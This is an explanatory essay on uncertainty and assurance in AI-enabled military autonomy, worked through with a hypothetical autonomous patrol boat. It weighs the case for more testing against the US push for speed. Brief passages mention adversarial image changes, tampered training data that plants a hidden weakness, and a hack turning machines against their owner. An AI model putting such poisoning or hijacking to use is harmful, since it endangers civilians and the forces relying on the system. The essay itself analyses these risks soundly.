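# Uncertainty in AI-enabled military autonomy and the case for demanding more assurance

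## What uncertainty and assurance mean in military autonomy

Military autonomy is the delegation of military tasks to machines that carry them out without continuous human control. These machines include aerial drones, loitering munitions (missiles that circle an area until they detect a target), and uncrewed ground vehicles, boats and submarines. Many now depend on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from example data, and nobody can fully predict how such software will behave in conditions its makers never tested. Engineers, officers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much evidence a force should have before it relies on such a system, and about whether any evidence would be enough for some uses.

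In the United States, the dispute coincides with a push for speed. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, meant to address an acquisition system slower than the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

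### Autonomy belongs to functions

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as delegating a task to a machine, with AI as one means of doing the task. Although people often call a whole boat or drone "autonomous", under this definition a single vessel can have a great deal of autonomy in one function and none in another.

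An imaginary uncrewed patrol boat watches a busy strait for an enemy's fast attack craft among ferries, tankers and fishing boats. It has to navigate without hitting anything, search by pointing its radar and cameras at the right stretch of water, and recognise targets by sorting each vessel it detects into a class such as "fishing boat" or "hostile". It may also have to engage, which means firing. A navy could let the boat navigate by itself for a week and still have a sailor make every decision to fire.

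The kind of weapon the navy has depends on the human operator's role in engaging targets. The boat is semi-autonomous if the operator selects each target, and human-supervised if the operator only monitors the boat and can halt an engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (updated in March 2026) takes these terms from Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. The term "autonomous weapon system" commonly means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. No international forum has agreed on a definition, however, and according to a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, different groups use competing ones and routinely mix them up.

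All of these versions of the boat could use the same recognition software, but its mistakes would have different consequences. A ferry wrongly labelled "hostile" gets a second look if a sailor checks each target, but its passengers may die if nobody does.

The functions also depend on one another's output. The guidebook divides the operation of a sample undersea vehicle into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. On the patrol boat, the camera and radar turn light and echoes into digital data (observe), recognition software interprets the data (orient), planning software chooses a course of action (decide), and the rudder or gun carries it out (act). A small fault in an early stage can grow in later ones. Department of Defense testers warn that a system can fail as a whole even when each component works.

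### Written software and learned components

Suppose an engineer writes the boat's collision-avoidance code by hand. The code might contain a rule such as "if another vessel will pass within 200 metres, turn to starboard". A reviewer can read the rule, trace it to a requirement, and test whether the boat obeys it. If a test fails, the engineer knows which line to look at.

The recognition software comes about differently. It is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from explicitly written rules. Engineers collect images of vessels, people label them, and a training program adjusts the component's internal numbers, usually written θ, until the average penalty for wrong answers is small:

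(1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the n images, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the component's answer, and L is the penalty, or loss. The sum covers only images that somebody collected, so the component's answer for any other image is an extrapolation. The choice of L also matters, because some mistakes are worse than others. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short 2021 guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), gives the example of a stop sign mistaken for a speed-limit sign. The patrol boat's designers must choose a number for how much worse it is to call a ferry hostile than to miss an attack craft.

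Training also involves chance, so repeated runs on the same data can produce different models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to take this into account. Dstl notes that when a learned component fails a test, it can be hard to know what to change.

All of this matters more because engineers have no complete specification of "hostile vessel" to check the component against. A missile boat flying an enemy flag is easy to classify, but a wooden fishing boat is hostile if its crew is laying mines rather than nets, and the two activities may look identical from a mile away. The law of war makes the same kind of distinction. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department attorney, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that some objects, such as tanks, are military by nature,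 while others become so only through their location, purpose or use.

Attempts to write the specification anyway tend to fail in one of two ways. The Department of Defense testers illustrate both with a robot arm that must avoid objects while grasping a tool. Engineers may specify the behaviour in detail, which produces contradictions (the arm must not touch objects, the arm must grasp the tool) or a list of forbidden objects that can never be complete. Or they may remove everything untestable, which leaves a requirement too general to guide anyone. For the patrol boat, a list of hostile hull types would be incomplete from the start, and "do not target civilians" gives a tester nothing to measure.

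In Dstl's account, the training images partially express the requirements by showing which kinds of vessel count as hostile and which do not. Engineers can also write and check some firm prohibitions, such as "never fire outside this box on the chart". But the central judgement, whether a vessel is hostile, depends on examples.

### Four sources of uncertainty

The first problem for the boat's designers is **sensor noise**. Spray covers the lens, waves return radar echoes, and two pictures of the same ship taken a second apart differ in thousands of pixels. The boat's software will give some of those pictures the wrong label, "fishing boat" or "hostile". Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world or the sensors and which more knowledge does not remove.

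**Gaps in data** cause a different kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more evidence can in principle reduce. For example, if the training set contains no picture of a local type of fishing boat with a tall mast and a covered deck, the component has no sound basis for classifying one. Developers could photograph the boats to fill this gap, but some data are too costly or too dangerous to collect. Developers then turn to simulated images, which can introduce flaws of their own.

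**Distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. It occurs, for example, when the navy trains the component on summer pictures from one sea and sends the boat to another in winter. The data may have had no gaps for the original job, but the job has changed. Even a change in the mix of traffic can be enough. Trumbull imagines a weapon that recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In an area with 20 armoured vehicles and 2 buses, about 1 percent of the objects it identifies as armoured vehicles will be buses. With 200 buses, the share rises to about half, although the software and its two error rates are the same.

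**An opponent who adapts** creates uncertainty on purpose. An enemy crew can paint its hull, broadcast a false identity, or sail in the middle of a fishing fleet. Some attacks target the software directly, with image changes too small for a person to notice or tampered training data that plants a hidden weakness. A failure rate from a sea trial is an average over the trial's conditions. An opponent who learns which of those conditions are worst will seek them out, so a system that made one error in a thousand during the trial can be wrong half the time in combat.

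### Three meanings of "irreducible"

People who call this uncertainty irreducible can mean quite different things, and a good deal of talking past one another comes from that.

They may mean that it is **random in itself**, as noise is for a given sensor. More testing will measure the noise of the boat's camera more exactly without reducing it, but a better camera or a second look from another angle can reduce its effect.

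They may mean that **no feasible work before fielding would remove it**. This is true of gaps in data and most distribution shift. Any single gap can be closed, but nobody can list or close them all. If twelve conditions matter (light, sea state, range, type of vessel and so on) and each has ten settings, there are a trillion combinations, and a simulator running a thousand a second would need more than thirty years to cover them. The Pentagon's test office acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. Residual uncertainty is what remains unknown after all feasible work. But it is still epistemic, and a season of operations in the strait will reduce some of it.

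Uncertainty may also be something **the opponent keeps renewing**. It is not random, because a navy can learn each of the opponent's tricks and retrain its software. But that knowledge goes out of date when the opponent changes its methods, which it has every reason to do once the old ones stop working. Distribution shift also belongs in this category when an enemy causes it, for instance by jamming.

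The right response depends on the source of the uncertainty, so a navy cannot choose one just from knowing that the uncertainty is "irreducible". Noise calls for design margins and better sensors. Gaps and natural shift call for more data and limits on where the boat may go, while an adaptive enemy calls for continuous testing.

### Assurance, and what it means to expect more of it

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Dstl distinguishes assurance from a guarantee. Engineers usually set out the argument in a document called an assurance case. They should look for negative as well as positive evidence, and Dstl adds that a team with no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough.

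Much of the evidence comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation, known together as TEVV. A test checks one function against a pass mark, for example whether the boat's component labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly. An evaluation combines many tests with trial use at sea into an overall judgement. Verification compares the system with its specification, and validation compares it with what the user needs. A boat might pass verification by meeting every written requirement but fail validation because it raises an alarm every ten minutes in heavy traffic, making it useless to a commander. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. Because nobody can fully specify "hostile vessel", assurance here depends less on verification and more on validation than it does for hand-written software.

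The words "in a stated use" refer to an operating envelope, the stated conditions of place, time, target, weather and interference in which a system may be used. The patrol boat's envelope might be a six-hour patrol in a marked area of the strait, in daylight and moderate seas. Narrowing the envelope is often the easiest way to reduce uncertainty. Trumbull's answer to the school-bus problem is to fly the weapon at night and keep it 500 feet from schools, which avoids most situations in which the error could occur without changing the software.

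How much assurance is enough depends on the likelihood of failure, its consequences, and exposure, meaning how many systems are in use and for how long. If the boat classifies 100 vessels a day and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong, one boat makes such an error about every hundred days, and a fleet of 500 makes about five a day. Dstl says the question of how much assurance is proportionate to a given risk remains unanswered.

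A named person, the risk owner, has to decide case by case whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and answers for it. This role matters more as autonomy grows, because responsibility for safety moves from the sailor at the controls towards designers, developers and testers, and can easily get lost among them. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, three senior officials make this decision for autonomous weapons, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive their review in cases of urgent military need. In Britain, JSP 936, a policy the Ministry of Defence published in 2024, governs military AI.

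When somebody demands "higher assurance" for learned systems, it is worth asking which of three demands they are making.

- **A lower tolerated failure rate.** The navy used to accept one civilian vessel in 1,000 wrongly labelled hostile and now accepts one in 10,000. The developers may have to build a better component, or the commander may have to accept a smaller envelope.
- **More or different evidence for the same rate.** The limit stays at one in 1,000, but the risk owner no longer takes the developer's word for it. Department of Defense policy already leans this way: testers must hold a separate set of data that the developers never see, and it must include examples unlike those in training.
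- **Evidence that continues after fielding.** The navy watches the boat in service, checks whether the incoming images have drifted away from the training data, and can go back to an earlier version of the software if performance drops.

The demands also differ in how much they delay a system and what resources they need. Requiring a lower failure rate or a longer trial can hold a system back for months or years, while monitoring in service mostly takes money, data links and people. Monitoring in service also means that some of the learning happens during real operations, with ferries in the strait. Existing procedures do not cover every kind of system. The Pentagon's 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, the training on labelled examples described above, and excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI until test methods for them mature.

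Dstl warns that without sufficient assurance, a system may be used too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late. Engineers such as Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, worry most about premature use, and want to close the gaps in assurance until AI-based systems match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. Officials behind the American push for speed regard slow acquisition as the greater danger. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, is among those who would rule out certain uses whatever tests show.

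## The case that more uncertainty calls for more assurance

Safety engineers and defence officials who want more assurance for learned systems seldom lay out their whole argument in one place. Their guidance and papers supply its steps:

1. Learned autonomy leaves residual uncertainty. After all feasible work, nobody can say how the system will behave in every situation it may meet.
2. The harm from a failure does not shrink because the failure was hard to foresee.
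3. A force's confidence in a system must match its reliance on that system.
4. Uncertainty lowers confidence. So a force that relies on a learned system as heavily as on a conventional one needs more evidence, tighter limits on use and closer monitoring.

Autonomous systems are valuable, as Dstl points out, because they can respond to situations nobody programmed them for. The same ability makes their behaviour hard to assure, so the uncertainty is hard to remove without making the systems less useful. A patrol boat that could handle only the situations its designers had foreseen would be easier to assure, but of little use in a crowded strait. Burton and colleagues trace the remaining uncertainty to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and expect some of it to persist whatever methods engineers use.

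Forgiving an accident that nobody could have foreseen, as people tend to do, reduces the blame but does not help the passengers of a ferry that the boat attacks by mistake. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* adds that the people who accept the uncertainty are often not the ones harmed, since military experiments too often harm civilians. The possible harm still depends on the boat's job. If an unarmed survey boat runs aground on an empty shore, its owner loses a boat, so the argument for more assurance is much weaker there than for an armed boat.

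The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) makes it official policy that confidence in an AI system must match the reliance placed on it. Risk owners must judge throughout a system's life whether the evidence supports the confidence they need. If a fast-changing situation leaves considerable uncertainty, they must understand that uncertainty and explain the risk to everyone involved in the operation. This duty does not require them to stop, but the ministry separately requires a halt when ethical risks become unacceptable.

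If a force relies on a system more than its confidence justifies, it can gather evidence until it has enough confidence, or it can rely on the system less, for example by limiting its use. The UK Ministry of Defence requires measures that bound a system's behaviour in space, time or function, partly because such bounds make the remaining risk easier to quantify. For example, a boat confined to a small area meets fewer kinds of vessel, so a month of trials covers a larger share of the situations it will encounter in service.

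### Who makes the argument, and in what form

Engineers at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS respond to greater uncertainty by narrowing how a system may be used. In *Closing the Gaps*, they avoid the word "autonomy" because it could imply a system that independently adapts its goals. They think nobody should consider such systems for safety-related tasks in open, changing surroundings, because engineers would have to assure the evolving goals as well as the behaviour. They accept machine learning only for specific tasks in a well-defined context. On the patrol boat, that would allow a learned component to classify vessels in a marked area, but not to decide the patrol's purpose.

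Burton and colleagues ask for better arguments as well as more data. They recommend causal models, which set out what affects what in the system and its surroundings. For the boat, such a model might link wind to spray, spray to poor camera contrast, and poor contrast to wrong labels. Engineers could then see that they had written a requirement for darkness but none for spray. Burton and colleagues also want assurance to be "reflective", meaning that engineers keep examining how strong their own case is and tell the risk owner where it is weak. They expect these additions to partly reduce the gaps but not close them.

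*AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan, 2023) makes an ethical case for more assurance. It argues that a state has duties before any war begins, including a duty to develop its weapons in ways that minimise both unjust resort to war and unjust fighting. Because AI-enabled weapons bring distinctive risks of both, the state must test them rigorously from "cradle to grave". On this view, assurance is an obligation rather than just a matter of prudence, and a state that skimped on testing would do wrong even if its weapons worked.

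In the United States, the argument is now about capacity. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support removing old barriers to military AI, which they call long overdue, but they worry that the Pentagon's ability to evaluate systems has not grown along with its use of them. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of frontier AI models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not assign an office or money to the work. Generative models also do many tasks and change constantly, so the results of a single test before fielding soon no longer apply to the model in use.

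Kane and Chaudhry offer a practical argument to readers who care mostly about speed, including supporters of the January 2026 strategy, which requires the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, they argue, its operators learn to distrust it and work around it. They also worry that operators will trust fluent, precise-looking advice too much. Which of these opposite outcomes occurs probably depends on the unit and the task, but in both cases operators don't know when the model is likely to be wrong, which they would learn from evaluation.

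Companies make the argument too. *Responsible Autonomy*, published by the British engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash in September 2026, advises defence organisations not to wait for certainty or complete regulation, but to build "justified confidence" from evidence in proportion to the risk. The aim is to understand uncertainty rather than eliminate it. The page ends with a business development manager's email address, which suggests that the firm has a commercial interest in the argument. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, by the trade body techUK, makes a similar case at national level. It counts more than 400 AI initiatives in the Ministry of Defence and describes Britain's evaluators as fragmented and under-resourced for the scale of procurement.

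Firms that sell assurance gain if armed forces decide they need more of it, so the firms' agreement adds little support to that conclusion. Their agreement doesn't count against the conclusion either, since the same reasoning appears in guidance from the British government, which has to pay for the extra work. Dstl's scientists do some of that work, so they are not wholly disinterested. The commercial interest is easier to see in how the firms argue. Frazer-Nash presents assurance as the way to get a system into service, and describes no case in which the evidence should keep one out. *Software-defined assurance*, by the military AI company Helsing, presents assurance as a continuous process that lets capabilities adapt. That is sound as far as it goes, but it also suits a supplier that wants to keep changing its software after the sale.

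### Failures a force cannot survive

Darryn Reid, a principal scientist in Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, also argues for tighter conditions, but on different grounds. In his lecture *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, he argues that a machine's good average performance is worth nothing if the force cannot withstand the machine's first serious failure. He separates normal failure, which a force can recover from, from decisive failure, which ends the operation.

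An average success rate can mislead when a single failure is fatal. Suppose a system succeeds on 99 percent of missions, and any failure destroys the force that sent it. If 100 separate forces each use it once, about 99 survive. If one force uses it on 100 missions in a row, its chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The success rate is the same in both cases, but a destroyed force can't go on to later missions. Mathematicians call a process ergodic when, roughly, the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel ones. Reid complains that almost all projects to build autonomous systems assume some form of ergodicity, and that war does not satisfy this assumption.

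He argues that a commander should first hedge against outcomes the force could not survive, then risk what it can stand to lose on gambles that might bring large gains. While relying on a hedge, the commander should look for signs that it is failing, because signs that it is working are weak evidence. Reid would apply the same thinking to simulators. Developers usually make them as realistic as possible and script the events, but he would give up some realism to get unscripted surprises.

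Reid's argument complicates the demand for more test data. He holds that more data reliably brings more information only when the process that generates it stays stable and well behaved, and an enemy has every reason to prevent that. This goes too far as an objection to testing in general, since a trial will reveal that a boat cannot tell a ferry from a frigate on a calm day. It is a much stronger objection to the hope that enough trials will anticipate an opponent. Reid's reasoning also permits less assurance when a machine is cheap and nobody is aboard or nearby, because losing it is then a normal failure. He counts turning intolerable failures into tolerable ones as one of the main uses of autonomy, so he thinks unit cost directly affects a machine's military usefulness, since a drone too expensive to lose does not serve that purpose.

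### Two fleets with the same average

The argument so far depends on the assumption that uncertainty about a failure rate is bad in itself, apart from the failures it leads people to expect. We can test that assumption with a hypothetical comparison.

A navy owns 1,000 identical uncrewed boats. Each has a known 1 percent chance of failing during an operation, whether or not the others fail. The navy should expect about 10 failures and will rarely see more than 20.

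A second navy also owns 1,000 boats, but its engineers are unsure of the failure rate. They give a 90 percent chance that the rate is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that some flaw makes it 9.1 percent. The expected number of failures is again 10:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10

| | Fleet with the known rate | Fleet with the uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation (typical spread around the average) | 3 | 27 |
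| Chance of more than 20 failures | 0.15% | 10% |
| Chance of more than 5 failures | 93% | 10% |

Almost all of the extra spread comes from not knowing the rate. Ordinary chance would contribute about 9 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation) even if the rate were known, and uncertainty about the rate adds another 729.

A decision-maker who cares only about averages can defensibly treat the two fleets alike. If each failure costs only the price of one boat, both navies should budget for ten boats. A government with dozens of such programmes, whose uncertainties are unrelated, could expect the good and bad surprises to roughly cancel out. On this view, the estimate already includes the uncertainty, and demanding extra assurance because of it counts the same risk twice.

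One answer is that harm can grow faster than the number of failures. Repair crews, rescue services and allied governments may be able to handle ten failures in an operation, while 91 may close the strait. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that twice as many failures do four times the damage. The average harm is then about 110 units for the fleet with the known rate and 838 for the fleet with the uncertain one, more than seven times as much. This answer depends on the assumption about harm, though. If six failures are enough to lose the operation and further failures hardly matter, the uncertain fleet is much the better choice, because it has a 90 percent chance of staying below six, compared with 7 percent for the other. Uncertainty about the rate is worse when a force can absorb a few failures but not many, and better when the known rate is already too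 high to accept. Reid's warning about decisive failure applies to both cases, because the choice depends on how many failures it takes to cause an unacceptable outcome.

Shared software weakens the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose the boats have an average failure rate of 1 percent, but every failure comes from one kind of radar interference that occurs on one day in a hundred and affects every boat. The navy then sees no failures on 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth. The average is still 10 a day. When several units fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Dstl tells assurance teams to look for such weaknesses in supposedly redundant systems, such as those trained on the same data. *The Safety of Autonomy* likewise maintains that the duty to find and remove single points of failure still applies to autonomous systems. Torges (2026), in *Single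 points of failure in military AI command*, extends the concern to a whole force, where one hack could turn a decisive share of the machines against their owner if they all had the same vulnerability.

Shared software also makes surprises less likely to cancel out across many programmes. Helsing intends its software to run on many kinds of hardware. This is efficient, but it could also put one hidden flaw into boats, drones and ground vehicles at once. The size of the problem depends on how much the systems have in common. Two boats with the same classifier but different radars, operating in different seas, won't necessarily fail at the same time.

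**The value of finding out first** should persuade even someone who cares only about averages. Suppose each navy sends 50 boats on a trial, in conditions that match the operation, and will send the other 950 only if none of the 50 fails. If the uncertain fleet has the 9.1 percent rate, at least one trial boat will fail more than 99 times in 100. If no boat fails, the chance that the fleet is flawed falls from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the navy can expect about one failure among the remaining 950. Across all outcomes, including those in which the navy keeps the remaining boats at home, the average number of failures drops from 10 to about 1.4, counting those in the trial. For the fleet with the known rate, the navy learns nothing from the same trial and should expect 9.5 failures among the other 950 boats whatever happens to the first 50.

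Because their averages are equal, the two fleets are equally good choices if the navy must decide at once. If it can test first, the uncertainty becomes an advantage, because there is a 90 percent chance that the uncertain fleet is ten times safer than its rival. Two rates so far apart are easy to distinguish, but finer differences need much larger trials. The trial would also hold back a sound fleet about one time in twenty, because a good boat can fail by chance.

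### A stricter failure rate, or better evidence

The four-step argument supports demanding more evidence better than it supports demanding a lower failure rate. According to the argument, confidence must match reliance, and confidence is always in some claim, such as "no more than one boat in a hundred will fail". Uncertainty about that claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but not a reason to replace "one in a hundred" with "one in a thousand".

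The UK Ministry of Defence likewise requires developers to show that a system meets its performance targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces or supplements an existing method, developers must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. If they are, the new system may only have to be "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning at least as good overall as the old method. A navy could therefore hold a learned system to the same failure rate as its predecessor while requiring far more proof.

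NCC Group, another company with an interest in selling assurance, warns in *Goal-based regulation* that a single overall figure can hide serious ways of failing. One of its examples is a maritime operator that tracks its average incident rate but overlooks near misses in congested waters. An autonomous patrol boat that ran aground less often than a crewed one, but fired on fishing boats more often, might similarly pass on total accidents. A risk owner would need separate figures for each kind of harm to decide whether the old targets were good enough.

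In practice, a demand for confidence can feel like a demand for a lower failure rate. Suppose a risk owner wants to be 95 percent sure that the failure rate is no higher than 1 percent. The fleet with the uncertain rate averages exactly 1 percent, but it does not qualify because there is a 10 percent chance that its true rate is far higher. After a trial of 50 boats with no failures, the risk owner can be about 99.9 percent sure, and the fleet qualifies under the same limit. A developer who cannot run such a trial has to aim for a rate well below the limit, so that even a pessimistic estimate meets it.

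Escalating harm calls for a different kind of limit. A navy that can cope with 20 failures but not with 91 could limit the chance of heavy losses, for example to no more than one chance in a hundred of losing over 20 boats in a day. The fleet with the known failure rate easily meets that limit, but the uncertain fleet does not meet it until it has passed its trial. A stricter limit on the average failure rate would work less well, because it would burden the fleet with the known rate and might still let through a fleet whose rare failures all came on the same day.

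Greater reliance on a component does call for a stricter failure rate. Suppose sailors used to check every target and caught nine of every ten ferries that the software had wrongly labelled hostile. If the navy removes the sailors and keeps the same software, ten times as many errors reach the gun. To keep the harm at its earlier level, the navy needs software that makes a tenth as many of those errors. The same is true if the fleet grows tenfold. Neither calculation depends on uncertainty, since both would hold for conventional software whose failure rate everybody knew exactly. Learned systems may well deserve stricter rates because forces want to use them in large numbers and with fewer people watching, but that is a different reason from the one in the four steps.

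The four steps also pose a problem for the demand for more evidence. Residual uncertainty is what is left after all the feasible work is done, so a risk owner who responds to it by asking for more work before fielding is asking for something nobody can deliver. The remaining options are to learn from the system in service or to rely on it less. The "reflective" approach that Burton and colleagues recommend is useful here because the risk owner can at least judge from an honest account of a weak assurance case how much to rely on that case. Dstl advises that a team that cannot make a convincing assurance case may need to build safety controls into the system with technology other than AI.

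More assurance also costs more, as Dstl acknowledges, and the argument leaves this cost out. It includes the harm a system might do once in use, but not the harm that occurs while its deployment is delayed. If the 50-boat trial took six months and crewed boats lost sailors in the strait during that time, those losses should be weighed against the eight or nine failures the trial was expected to prevent.

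## The case that delay is the greater risk

In the AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, US defense secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system does and what people want from it, so he probably meant that a force should tolerate some misbehaviour from its AI to have it sooner.

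Three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX's site in Texas. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that barriers to "test and evaluation", among other things, are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He may want to remove obstacles to testing, such as a long wait for a test range. But the memo also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which could include the tests themselves.

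Delay should count as a risk because the deaths it causes are easy to overlook. An official who approves a weapon that kills the wrong people may face an inquiry, but if he holds back a sound weapon for a year, the soldiers it would have saved die from ordinary enemy action and nobody connects their deaths with the delay. Even well-meaning officials will therefore tend to be too cautious. Hegseth went further than correcting for this tendency, because he declared in advance which risk was larger. Five arguments support him, some much better than others.

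### Rivals set the pace

Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which cycle time and adoption rates are decisive. A weapon deters an enemy only if it is in service when the enemy decides whether to attack, and the enemy chooses when that is. Speed also matters during a war. If an opponent changes its jamming every month and a navy needs a year to approve new software, the navy's boats will always be running software designed for jamming that the opponent has since changed.

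The argument predates this administration. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a programme to field cheap drones in large numbers might bring forward decisions on lethal autonomous weapons. According to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, the United States was in the minority that declined to support a resolution on autonomous weapons, because it wanted to keep its lead over China and Russia. Barrett (2026) reports in *'It's not science fiction'* that defence industry speakers at a September panel worry about rivals' AI agents that operate with less oversight than American ones.

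Hill and Gerras (2024) take the argument furthest in *Beyond Belief*, an essay for the Army War College. They argue that moral concerns should not limit the development of AI that makes lethal decisions independently. In their view, such objections have a "dismal record" of stopping horrible weapons, and people are better at governing a military technology once it has spread.

Even if they are right about prohibitions, that isn't a reason for a force to test less. A rival's progress is a reason to have working weapons soon, but a boat doesn't work if an enemy can fool it with a coat of paint. Governing weapons after they spread also requires knowing how they behave.

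The race argument is strongest where each side keeps adapting to the other, as with jamming, because an outdated system performs badly however well its makers tested it. It is a weaker reason for general haste, because the rival can do the same. If both sides halve their testing, neither gains a lead and both end up with less reliable weapons. Haste may also make a crisis harder to control. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* accepts that machines can out-fly and out-shoot people, but argues that deterrence still depends on people's ability to imagine what comes next.

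### Field use yields evidence that trials cannot

No trial can include a tactic that the opponent has not yet invented. Hegseth's memo therefore calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators get AI early, report back within days, and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. In September he drew a similar lesson from Ukraine, saying that the ability to adapt mattered more than any one type of drone. This is a strong argument for fielding AI early when the uncertainty comes from an opponent who keeps changing tactics.

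How much a force learns in the field depends on whether it can detect its failures. An operator usually knows at once when jamming brings down a drone, but if a patrol boat's software labels a vessel hostile and the boat sinks it, the navy may never find out whether the crew were laying mines or fishing nets. Combat often fails to supply "ground truth", the correct answer against which engineers check a label. An analyst who reviews the boat's video sees the same blurred picture that misled the software. If the software labels an attack craft "fishing boat" and the patrol boat sails on, nobody has a reason to check the label.

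The data that do come back are biased. Say that 100 drones leave and 60 return, and 3 of the 60 have logs showing a navigation fault. The fault rate looks like 5 percent, but if the same fault brought down half of the 40 missing drones, the true rate is 23 percent.

A force could correct for some of this by investigating a random sample of its engagements, but the January memo gives units little reason to do so. Hegseth ordered metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and wants future funding to depend mainly on usage and impact. The unclassified text does not require units to count wrong targets. Units that need money therefore have an incentive to use their AI often, but not to look for its mistakes.

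Militaries can also gather a lot of field evidence without letting the software decide anything. A navy can run its new recognition software on a crewed boat in "shadow mode", where the software labels every vessel but controls nothing, and compare its labels with the sailors' own. This would test the software in real weather and among real fishing fleets from the first day. But to learn how an enemy reacts to an armed boat that acts by itself, the navy would need to field one.

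### Cheap machines can be allowed to fail

In June 2025, President Trump ordered the military to buy low-cost American drones, and the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* cites that order as one of its foundations. A low price changes how reliable a machine needs to be. Suppose a $5,000 drone reaches its target 60 percent of the time and a $50,000 drone reaches it 95 percent of the time. Each success costs about $8,300 with the cheap drone and $52,600 with the expensive one. If further testing and redesign made the cheap drone as reliable as the expensive one but tripled its price, each success would cost about $15,800, nearly twice as much as before. The force would do better to accept the failures and buy more drones. Reid's point about turning intolerable failures into tolerable ones follows the same reasoning.

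Numbers matter to defenders as well. At the panel Barrett covered, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, said officers on the ground worry less about the cost of each shot than about running out of interceptors.

But "expendable" describes only the owner's loss. If the $5,000 drone hits a bus, the passengers suffer the same harm as they would from an expensive missile. Low prices can also add to the danger, because a force launches more drones. Half a million dollars buys 100 of the cheap drones or 10 of the expensive ones. If every launch has one chance in 200 of hitting a bystander, the force should expect 0.5 accidents from the cheap batch and 0.05 from the expensive one. That is ten times as many accidents for about six times as many targets reached.

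Defensive systems used at home also put bystanders at risk. American commanders may now act against drones beyond a base's fence line, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, so failures may happen over people's homes. *Defending the Homeland* also recounts how US Customs and Border Protection ran a test near Fort Bliss, on the Mexican border, without coordinating with the civil aviation authority, causing an uproar that reached the White House and Congress.

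A drone's low price is therefore a reason to do less testing of whether it arrives, but not of what it hits.

### The fair comparison is with fallible humans

Short (2020), a technology director at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, points out in *Opportunities in autonomy* that people are unpredictable too. Nobody can analyse a person's brain to find out exactly why they made a decision, so we rely on past performance, certified training and safeguards. On this view, the patrol boat's software should be compared with the tired sailor it would replace. If the sailor wrongly labels one ferry in 500 as hostile and the software one in 1,000, a navy that keeps the sailor on watch until the software reaches one in 10,000 will make this mistake twice as often in the meantime.

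Error rates are a fair way to compare a sailor with software on a single vessel, but they can mislead when a navy uses many copies of the same software, because the copies share their mistakes. If the boat can fire only when two sailors agree, and each is wrong 2 percent of the time with unrelated errors, both will be wrong about the same vessel 0.04 percent of the time. Software that is wrong 1 percent of the time is more accurate than either sailor. But a second copy that receives the same image will give the same answer, so the pair of copies is still wrong 1 percent of the time, 25 times as often as the pair of sailors.

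Real sailors fall between these extremes. They share training and orders, and one false intelligence report can mislead a whole crew, so their errors are correlated, but less so than those of copies of the same software.

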